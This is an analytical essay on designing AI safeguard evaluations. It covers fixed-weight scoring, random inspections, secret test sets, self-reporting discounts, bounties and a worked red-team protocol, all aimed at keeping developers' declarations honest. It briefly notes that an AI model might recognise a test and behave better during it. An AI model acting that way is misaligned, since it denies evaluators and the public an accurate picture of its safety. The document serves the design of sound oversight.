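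*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* later compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 violators that hadn't. It also found that companies tended to disclose faults in their reporting, and that large companies used the policy more than small ones. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led more companies to use the policy.

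Inspections may still affect what companies do after they report their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Explicit threats of punishment and a poor compliance record made them less likely to do so. In related work on the Audit Policy, Short and Toffel found that regulators gave companies less scrutiny after they disclosed violations, and that these companies' compliance and environmental performance improved. A company that discloses a minor violation may therefore be a careful one, even though the disclosure reveals little about its worst problems.

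AI developers could respond similarly to such a policy. A developer that gets credit for each flaw it discloses could report dozens of harmless jailbreaks but not that attackers hijack its agent half the time. Repairing the agent might delay a launch, while admitting the jailbreaks would do the developer almost no harm. A count of disclosures would make this developer look unusually open.

### Which of these conditions AI safeguards meet

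The three industries differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate what makes reports honest. The best evidence comes from Germany, where the same banks gave lower risk estimates when those estimates affected their capital requirements. Comparing the rules is still useful because each industry's rules lacked something different.

| | What outcomes can reveal a false report? | What does a false report cost? | Who checks independently? |
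|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trading | Results on about 250 days a year | A higher capital multiplier, up to a limit, and more scrutiny | Supervisors |
| Bank loans | A few defaults a year | No set penalty for a poor model | Supervisors, mainly when approving the model |
| British networks | Spending over a whole price control | More as the error grows, but little for small errors | Ofgem, partly using companies' forecasts |
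| US polluters | Violations that inspectors find | The full fine if caught | EPA inspectors |
| AI safeguards | Many attack trials, but few confirmed attacks in use | Usually nothing specific | Some outside evaluators, mostly by invitation |

False reports are easier to detect when results are frequent. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 companies and reports a 0.38% chance of default for each, when the true figure is 0.54%. It should expect 5.4 defaults a year instead of 3.8, but chance could easily produce that difference. Agent hijacking evaluations can produce results often, as trading does, because an evaluator can run hundreds of attack trials in a few days. Those trials would very likely expose a developer that claimed a hold rate of 0.80 when the true rate was 0.50.

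Checking a developer's claims about biology misuse is more like checking a bank's claims about its loans. Strong safeguards fail too rarely for a modest number of trials to expose an exaggerated claim, and successful misuse after release may never be discovered. An evaluator can therefore check claims about hijacking far more easily than claims about biology misuse, the harm that worries governments most.

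But frequent results didn't keep banks honest about their trading. The penalty was capped, came late and did the least to deter the banks in the most trouble. AI developers face even weaker penalties for overconfidence. Under California's SB 53, the fine for a false statement about catastrophic risk depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The White House accord has no fines. A developer whose declared hold rate turns out to be far too high may suffer bad publicity, but neither the law nor the accord imposes a charge based on the size of the error.

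Independent inspection of AI is also patchy. The EPA could enter a factory that hadn't disclosed anything, and through ordinary enforcement it found the emissions that companies mostly didn't disclose under the Audit Policy. CAISI, UK AISI and METR have found weaknesses that developers missed or played down, but they usually depend on the developer for access to anything beyond the public product. European regulators can demand more access under the AI Act.

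Researchers caught the German banks partly because the interest rates the banks charged showed what they believed about risk. AI developers also leave evidence of their beliefs outside the numbers they report. If a company declares a hold rate of 0.95 against hijacking but won't let its own agents read staff email, or refuses to compensate customers for hijacks, an evaluator has reason to doubt the number.

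## Which designs use a developer's declaration without being misled by it?

An evaluator that doubts a developer's declaration can still use it to decide how to divide trials among domains, provided the declaration doesn't affect the expected score. The evaluator runs trials in every domain, estimates each hold rate from that domain's trials alone, and averages the estimates using weights fixed beforehand. In the three-domain example, the expected score is then 0.75 whatever the developer declares. A developer that persuades the evaluator to test mostly biology makes the biology estimate more precise, but no higher on average.

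### Steering the tests but not the score

The developer can still make the score noisier. With *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ trials in the three domains, the standard error of the average (its typical chance error) is

(1/3) × √(0.0475/*n*₁ + 0.16/*n*₂ + 0.25/*n*₃),

where each numerator is the hold rate times one minus the hold rate.

| Split of 100 trials (biology, cyber, hijacking) | Standard error | Expected breaks |
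|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.039 | 25 |
| Most precise (19, 36, 45) | 0.037 | 31 |
| Steered to biology (80, 10, 10) | 0.068 | 11 |

The most precise split, called Neyman allocation, gives each domain trials in proportion to the square root of its numerator. An evaluator needs honest guidance to find this split, and it requires only about nine percent fewer trials than an even split. Bad guidance wastes far more trials, since 100 trials split 80/10/10 are no more precise than 33 divided evenly.

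Extra noise can also help a weak developer. If the evaluator approves any release with a measured average of at least 0.80, this developer passes by luck about 10% of the time with an even split and 23% of the time with the 80/10/10 split. The evaluator can remove most of that advantage by requiring the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to be at least 0.80, because noise widens the interval.

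Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that this kind of estimate is right on average however the evaluator divides its trials among the groups, as long as each group gets at least one. To reduce the cost of marking AI models' answers, they used a weaker model to predict which questions a stronger one would be unsure about. For the same precision, their method needed 22.9% fewer marked answers on average than random sampling. A rival method that reweighted each answer individually did no better than random sampling, because wrong predictions produced very large weights. The tests used exam questions with known answers, so the reduction may differ for attacks.

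Their formula also limits how much the guidance can change the division of trials among groups. It adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so among groups of equal size none gets more than 1.67 times as many trials as another. Applied to the developer's stated hold rates, the formula would give a standard error of 0.038 if the rates were true and 0.040 if the developer had swapped its biology and hijacking figures. Using the developer's statements this way carries almost no risk, but it also barely helps the evaluator.

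The evaluator may be able to divide its trials without the developer's help. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, suggests a small first round to estimate how much results vary in each domain, then a second round with more trials where they vary more. But the first round can mislead too. Ten trials in biology would produce no breaks 60% of the time, and this method would then assign biology no more trials, so the evaluator should set a minimum for each domain.

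Honest guidance from the developer helps much more when a flaw is hard to find from outside. Suppose an expert has a 5% chance each day of finding a particular hole in an email agent's filter, and a 50% chance once the developer has explained how the filter works. Over ten days, the expert finds it about 40% of the time without the explanation and almost always with it.

An evaluator can keep two testing budgets. It divides the first evenly across the areas being tested and uses those results for the score. It spends the second wherever the developer expects failures, and uses those results only for repairs. A developer that fears embarrassment may still direct the evaluator to the wrong areas, but that can waste only the second budget.

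### Random inspections outside the declared scope

Fixed weights don't help if the developer keeps a weak domain out of the test. The evaluator can deter this by inspecting undeclared domains at random.

Suppose hiding a weak domain gains the developer *g* if nobody inspects it. If the evaluator does inspect it, the developer gains nothing and pays a penalty *F*. With an inspection probability of *q*, hiding the domain is worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* on average. The developer does better to declare the weakness when this is negative, which means

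*q* > *g*/(*g* + *F*).

If hiding the domain is worth $10 million, a $1 million penalty works only if the evaluator inspects at least 91% of the time. A $20 million penalty needs a 33% chance of inspection, and a $90 million penalty only 10%.

An inspection may also miss the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in the controls inspected. A given fault then has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and a 69% chance over three. It recommends better detection and targeting more than additional auditors. Faults are easy to detect in the weakest safeguards. If a safeguard holds only half the time, five trials have a 97% chance of breaking it at least once.

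An evaluator must divide its inspections when it has several undeclared domains to cover. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning AI reviews with *Stackelberg security games*, in which a defender commits to a randomised plan and an attacker observes the plan before choosing a target. The US air marshals, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used these games to schedule patrols.

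The same reasoning applies to a developer choosing which weakness to hide. Suppose hiding a weakness would be worth $10 million in one undeclared domain, $5 million in a second and $2 million in a third. With a $20 million penalty, the evaluator must inspect these domains with probabilities of at least 0.33, 0.20 and 0.09 to deter hiding. These add up to 0.62, so one inspection per developer is enough. With a $5 million penalty, they add up to 1.45, and the evaluator needs two inspections.

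The evaluator also has to carry out the inspections it announces. Suppose an inspection costs it $200,000 and catching a hidden weakness is worth $2 million to it. If it decides each time whether to inspect, it will do so only when it thinks at least 10% of developers are hiding something. Hiding therefore settles at about 10% however large the penalty is, and a larger penalty makes the evaluator inspect less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in its model and links it to the "paradox of penalties" in earlier work, though researchers have debated whether the paradox holds when inspections are repeated. A law or contract that fixes the inspection rate avoids the problem.

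Inspections are much less useful if the product can recognise them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists several products that behaved differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars switched to a low-emission mode, some smartphones ran faster during common benchmarks, and HP printers accepted other companies' ink in tests but rejected it after a later update. An inspector should therefore use ordinary paid accounts and imitate customers' traffic. Even that may not be enough, because an AI model might recognise a test and behave better without anyone at the company intending it, which is the paper's main concern.

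### Secret tests and how they leak

Random testing might even lead a developer to fix weaknesses the evaluator has never heard of. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, models how this could work. In the model, society cares about a large set of tasks, some more than others, and the evaluator and the developer each know only part of the set. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer builds its model, and then the test takes place.

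If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator doesn't know every task, for any fixed list there is some possible set of tasks where the developer's best choice falls short of what is best for society.

Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret list. The developer does best to prepare for everything that might be on it. A developer that has seen agent hijacking in its own tests would prepare for it, even if the evaluator had never heard of hijacking, as long as it thought the evaluator might have. Truong and colleagues show that the shortfall from the best outcome for society is at most

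4 × *B* × TV.

Here *B* is the most that the choice of model can change performance on any one task. TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how far the developer's expected mix of test tasks is from a mix weighted by how much each task matters. Suppose the three domains matter equally, but the developer expects a 50% chance of a biology task, 30% of cyber and 20% of hijacking. TV is half the sum of the differences, or 0.17. If *B* is 0.5, the shortfall could be as much as 0.33. This limit is too loose to predict a score, but it implies that there is no shortfall when the developer expects each task in proportion to how much it matters.

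The test becomes less secret each time the evaluator repeats it, because the developer sees which tasks came up. In the paper's model, after *t* rounds of *k* tasks from a universe of *N*, the limit is 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). With 400 tasks and eight per round, the fraction *kt*/(*kt* + *N*) is 0.17 after ten rounds and 0.50 after fifty. Using fewer tasks per round slows the loss of secrecy but makes each score noisier, since the variance of the average is roughly proportional to 1/*k*.

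The evaluator can compensate by adding tasks where its coverage is thin, guided by incident reports and users' complaints. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks from an existing benchmark. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator initially knew only tasks that used four of them. Without new tasks, the developer's model kept drifting from the ideal, and it drifted faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator added tasks, the gap grew at first and then shrank. The combination of revealing many tasks and updating slowly worked worst, and the researchers think many benchmarks do this.

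No real developer took part in these simulations, and the theory depends on beliefs that outsiders can't easily observe. A developer that is sure the evaluator knows nothing about hijacking won't prepare for it. An evaluator that negotiates the scope with the developer may also reveal its list before the first test. Secret tests are harder for the public to check, and new ones take time to add. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

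### Smaller penalties for faults the developer reports first

A developer that discloses a known weakness can save the evaluator the work of finding it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of letting offenders report themselves. The authority doesn't have to spend resources detecting them, and they face a certain penalty rather than an uncertain one.

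If the penalty for a hidden weakness is $40 million and the evaluator would find it 20% of the time, hiding it costs the developer $8 million on average. If the evaluator charges $7.9 million for a weakness that the developer reports first, reporting it is slightly cheaper than hiding it, and having the weakness costs almost as much as before. If 30 out of 100 developers have such a weakness, all 30 report it, and the evaluator inspects 20% of the other 70, which takes 14 inspections instead of 20.

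The charge for reporting a weakness has to match the chance that the evaluator would find it. If that chance is only 5%, hiding the weakness costs $2 million on average, and no developer will pay $7.9 million to report it. Waiving the charge would bring in more reports, but developers would lose a financial reason to fix weaknesses before the evaluator arrived. Developers must also report before the evaluator draws the domains for inspection, or they will wait to see whether the domain with the weakness is chosen.

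A single discount for every fault would mostly lead developers to report the faults that inspectors find easily, much as the EPA's policy mostly led companies to report paperwork violations. If the penalty is $40 million, the charge for reporting a biology jailbreak that inspectors would find 2% of the time must be below $800,000. The charge for a hijacking fault that they would find half the time could be almost $20 million. It seems perverse to charge less for the more dangerous fault. The evaluator can correct this by raising the full penalty for hiding a biology fault, which allows a higher charge for reporting one.

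### What a developer will stake on its claim

An evaluator can also judge a developer's confidence by how much money the developer is willing to lose. In 2002 Stuart Schechter proposed that software companies offer a reward for the first report of each new flaw and let the reward grow until someone claims it. Ozment (2004) explains in *Bug Auctions* that if a $1,000 reward stands unclaimed, breaking the product probably costs at least $1,000, and buyers can compare that figure with a competitor's.

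A large enough reward for breaking a safeguard can separate developers with strong safeguards from those with weak ones, because the latter expect to pay more often. Suppose looking confident is worth $1 million in sales, and someone will claim the reward with probability 5% if the safeguard is strong and 50% if it is weak. Any reward between $2 million and $20 million is then worth offering only if the safeguard is strong. A $25,000 prize, like the one in OpenAI's biology bounty, would cost even a developer with a weak safeguard $12,500 on average, so outsiders can't infer much about the company's confidence from it, though it may attract useful reports.

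An unclaimed reward is also weak evidence unless skilled people have tried to win it. Ozment lists several ways a company could cheat testers, such as refusing to pay or having an accomplice report a planted flaw to reset a large reward. A trusted third party that judges the reports and holds the money in escrow would prevent some of these and make others riskier. Testers might also cheat by selling a flaw to criminals after reporting it or conspiring with an employee who plants one.

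Ozment thought the company had no workable way to rig the result against its customers, but in an AI bounty it can, because it defines what counts as a win. A prize for a single prompt that gets past the safeguards on every question may stay unclaimed while attackers get useful answers by easier means.

Rewards also influence where researchers look. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines Google's decision in July 2024 to raise its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 while leaving its lowest tier unchanged. Researchers found about six flaws in the most sensitive systems in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after it. Rewards had much less effect on the total number of flaws found. Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the average payment would increase that total by about 20%. Experienced researchers turned to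 the better-paid targets, and a few very productive newcomers joined. The top-tier numbers are small, most of the study's team worked at Google, and a new cloud bounty that October may have contributed to the increase.

A developer whose model is vulnerable to hijacking could draw researchers away from that weakness, without putting it out of scope, by offering $100,000 for biology flaws and only $1,000 for hijacking flaws. The evaluator should therefore set the ratio between the prizes, even if the developer chooses the total amount.

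A regulator could require every developer to put money at risk. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses an entry fee combined with a licence whose value depends on test results. For example, the fee might be $900,000, and the licence might be worth $1 million if the safeguard holds in a trial and nothing if it breaks. Only a developer whose safeguard holds more than 90% of the time can expect to profit, so the others stay away.

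Such a scheme can't enforce every kind of rule. Apart from a technical condition, Singh and colleagues prove that it can admit all the good developers and deter all the bad ones only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. Rules that set separate minimums for several domains don't meet this requirement. Suppose a rule requires a hold rate above 0.90 in both biology and hijacking. System A holds 82% of the time in biology and always in hijacking, and system B does the reverse. Both fail, but a product that switches between them at random, using each half the time, holds 91% of the time in each domain and passes. Its expected payment is the average of A's and B's, so a licence that deters the developers of A and B also deters the developer of the compliant product.

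Requiring a minimum equally weighted average avoids this problem, but it lets strong biology safeguards make up for weak hijacking ones. An evaluator that wants a minimum in every domain has to test each domain and refuse approval directly if any falls below it.

The red team's own financial stakes can also affect its results. In the worked example by Clymer and colleagues, contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, bounty hunters get paid only when they succeed, and the developer drops contractors who do much worse than their peers. Clymer and colleagues also say contractors shouldn't own shares in the developer. Suppose a tester owns $500,000 of its shares and expects a blocked launch to cut their value by 4%. Finding a serious flaw would cost that tester $20,000, so a $10,000 bonus wouldn't cover the loss. But paying for every break tempts testers to count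 trivial answers, so someone outside the team should judge the results.

### A list that must say "not tested"

An evaluator can make omissions visible by giving developers a standard list of domains. For each domain, the developer must either report a result and the test conditions or write "not tested". A developer that wants to hide a bad result then has to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than an omission.

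The headline figure should also show that a domain is untested. If the developer writes "not tested" for agent hijacking, the evaluator should print the possible range of the three-domain average, 0.58 to 0.92, instead of 0.875, the average of the two tested domains.

Some results are too dangerous to publish, so the list also needs an entry for "tested but withheld". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes something similar for researchers, with a committee that would record what they withhold, why, who may see it, and when to reconsider. It also proposes random spot checks of research materials to make fabrication riskier. It acknowledges that people can keep filling in a checklist after it has stopped changing what they do.

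A list of what has been tested takes little effort to make, but its usefulness depends on how its categories are defined. If ten attempts by a beginner were enough to mark all cyber misuse as tested, the entry would mean almost nothing, so each entry should give the number of trials, the attackers' skill and the model version. The evaluator should write the list, and the developer should be required to add any products or attacks missing from it.

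### Who may see the declaration

An honest declaration is useful to attackers. In the three-domain example, an attacker who picks a domain at random succeeds 25% of the time on one attempt, while one who has read the declaration can choose hijacking and succeed 50% of the time. Keeping the declaration secret matters more for a gap in a biology filter that might take an expert days to find than for hijacking, where anyone could probably find the weakness in a few easy attempts.

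Security games help determine what the evaluator should publish. Kim and colleagues design for an attacker who can see the defender's plan, reasoning that a plan that survives partial leaks should also work against someone who knows less. The evaluator can and must publish the probability of inspection, because a developer that doesn't know it won't be deterred by it. The evaluator should keep the outcome of the draw secret until the inspection begins, and known weak points secret until the developer has repaired them.

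If a developer published a high hold rate for its weakest safeguard to deceive attackers, it would also mislead customers, and attackers could check the figure with a few attempts. Decoys are a better form of deception because they don't mislead customers. Kovařík and colleagues mention honeypots, which are fake targets that antivirus companies set up to attract malicious software. Some viruses check whether a machine is a honeypot, so the companies build more convincing ones.

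Keeping the declaration confidential also removes the sales motive for exaggerating. But it weakens public accountability, because outsiders can't later compare the claim with the result.

A sealed declaration is a reasonable compromise. The developer gives the full document to the evaluator and publishes a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the document. Finding a different document with the same code is practically impossible, so the developer can't change its claim later. After the repairs, it publishes the document, and anyone can check that it matches the code. The document should contain some random digits, because otherwise an attacker could compute the code for every hold rate from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

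### A worked protocol

A single test can combine these measures. Suppose the evaluator lists nine domains, including the three in the example, and has the budget for 170 attack trials.

1. The evaluator publishes the list, the test conditions and the penalty. It promises to measure the three main domains with equal weights and to inspect two of the other six at random.
2. The developer fixes the version under test and submits a sealed declaration. For each domain, it states a hold rate or writes "not tested". It can report known faults at a reduced charge.
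3. A red team that hasn't seen the declaration runs 30 trials in each main domain. These alone determine the score, with a standard error of 0.041.
4. A second team reads the declaration and runs 40 trials where the developer expects failures. The results go to the developer for repairs.
5. The evaluator draws the two extra domains and runs 20 trials in each through ordinary accounts. If the developer stated a hold rate of 0.90 and the safeguard breaks six or more times, it pays the penalty.
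6. The evaluator publishes the result for each domain, including every "not tested". It releases the declaration and the details of the attacks after the repairs.

An honest developer can expect a score of 0.75, and the second team should find about 20 breaks in agent hijacking. If the developer claims a hold rate of 0.95 for hijacking, its expected score is still 0.75, but the second team tests cyber misuse instead and finds only about eight breaks. However, the first team will break the hijacking safeguard in about 15 of 30 trials, when a true rate of 0.95 would produce one or two breaks. The evaluator will then know the claim was wrong and can send the second team back to hijacking. The evaluator can also pay the developer a small sum under a proper scoring rule, to discourage exaggerations too small for 30 trials to reveal.

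Suppose one of the other six domains has a true hold rate of 0.50, the developer states 0.90, and hiding the weakness is worth $10 million. The evaluator inspects that domain a third of the time, and 20 trials expose the false claim 98% of the time, so the penalty must exceed about $21 million to deter it. An honest developer with a true rate of 0.90 has a 1.1% chance of failing an inspection by chance. With a $21 million penalty and a one-in-three chance of inspection, that risk has an expected cost of about $80,000 per domain. The developer could avoid it by writing "not tested", but customers would see that.

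Evaluators and companies have tried many of the parts separately. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. The table shows the closest precedent for each part.

| Part of the protocol | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Inside guidance for the red team | OpenAI's work with UK AISI on biological misuse |
| The same secret attacks for every system | The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark |
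| Forecasts recorded before the result | OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour in ordinary conversations |
| Random checks by a second team | The pollution audits in Gujarat |
| Reduced penalties for reported faults | The EPA's Audit Policy |
| A list that shows omissions | ISO 27001's statement of applicability |
| Penalties after random inspection of AI safeguards | No known case |

An evaluator could run most of this protocol with only the developer's consent. The penalty is the exception, because a developer with a serious weakness to hide wouldn't volunteer to risk $21 million. A law could impose the penalty, or a large customer, such as a government department, could make it a condition of buying the system.
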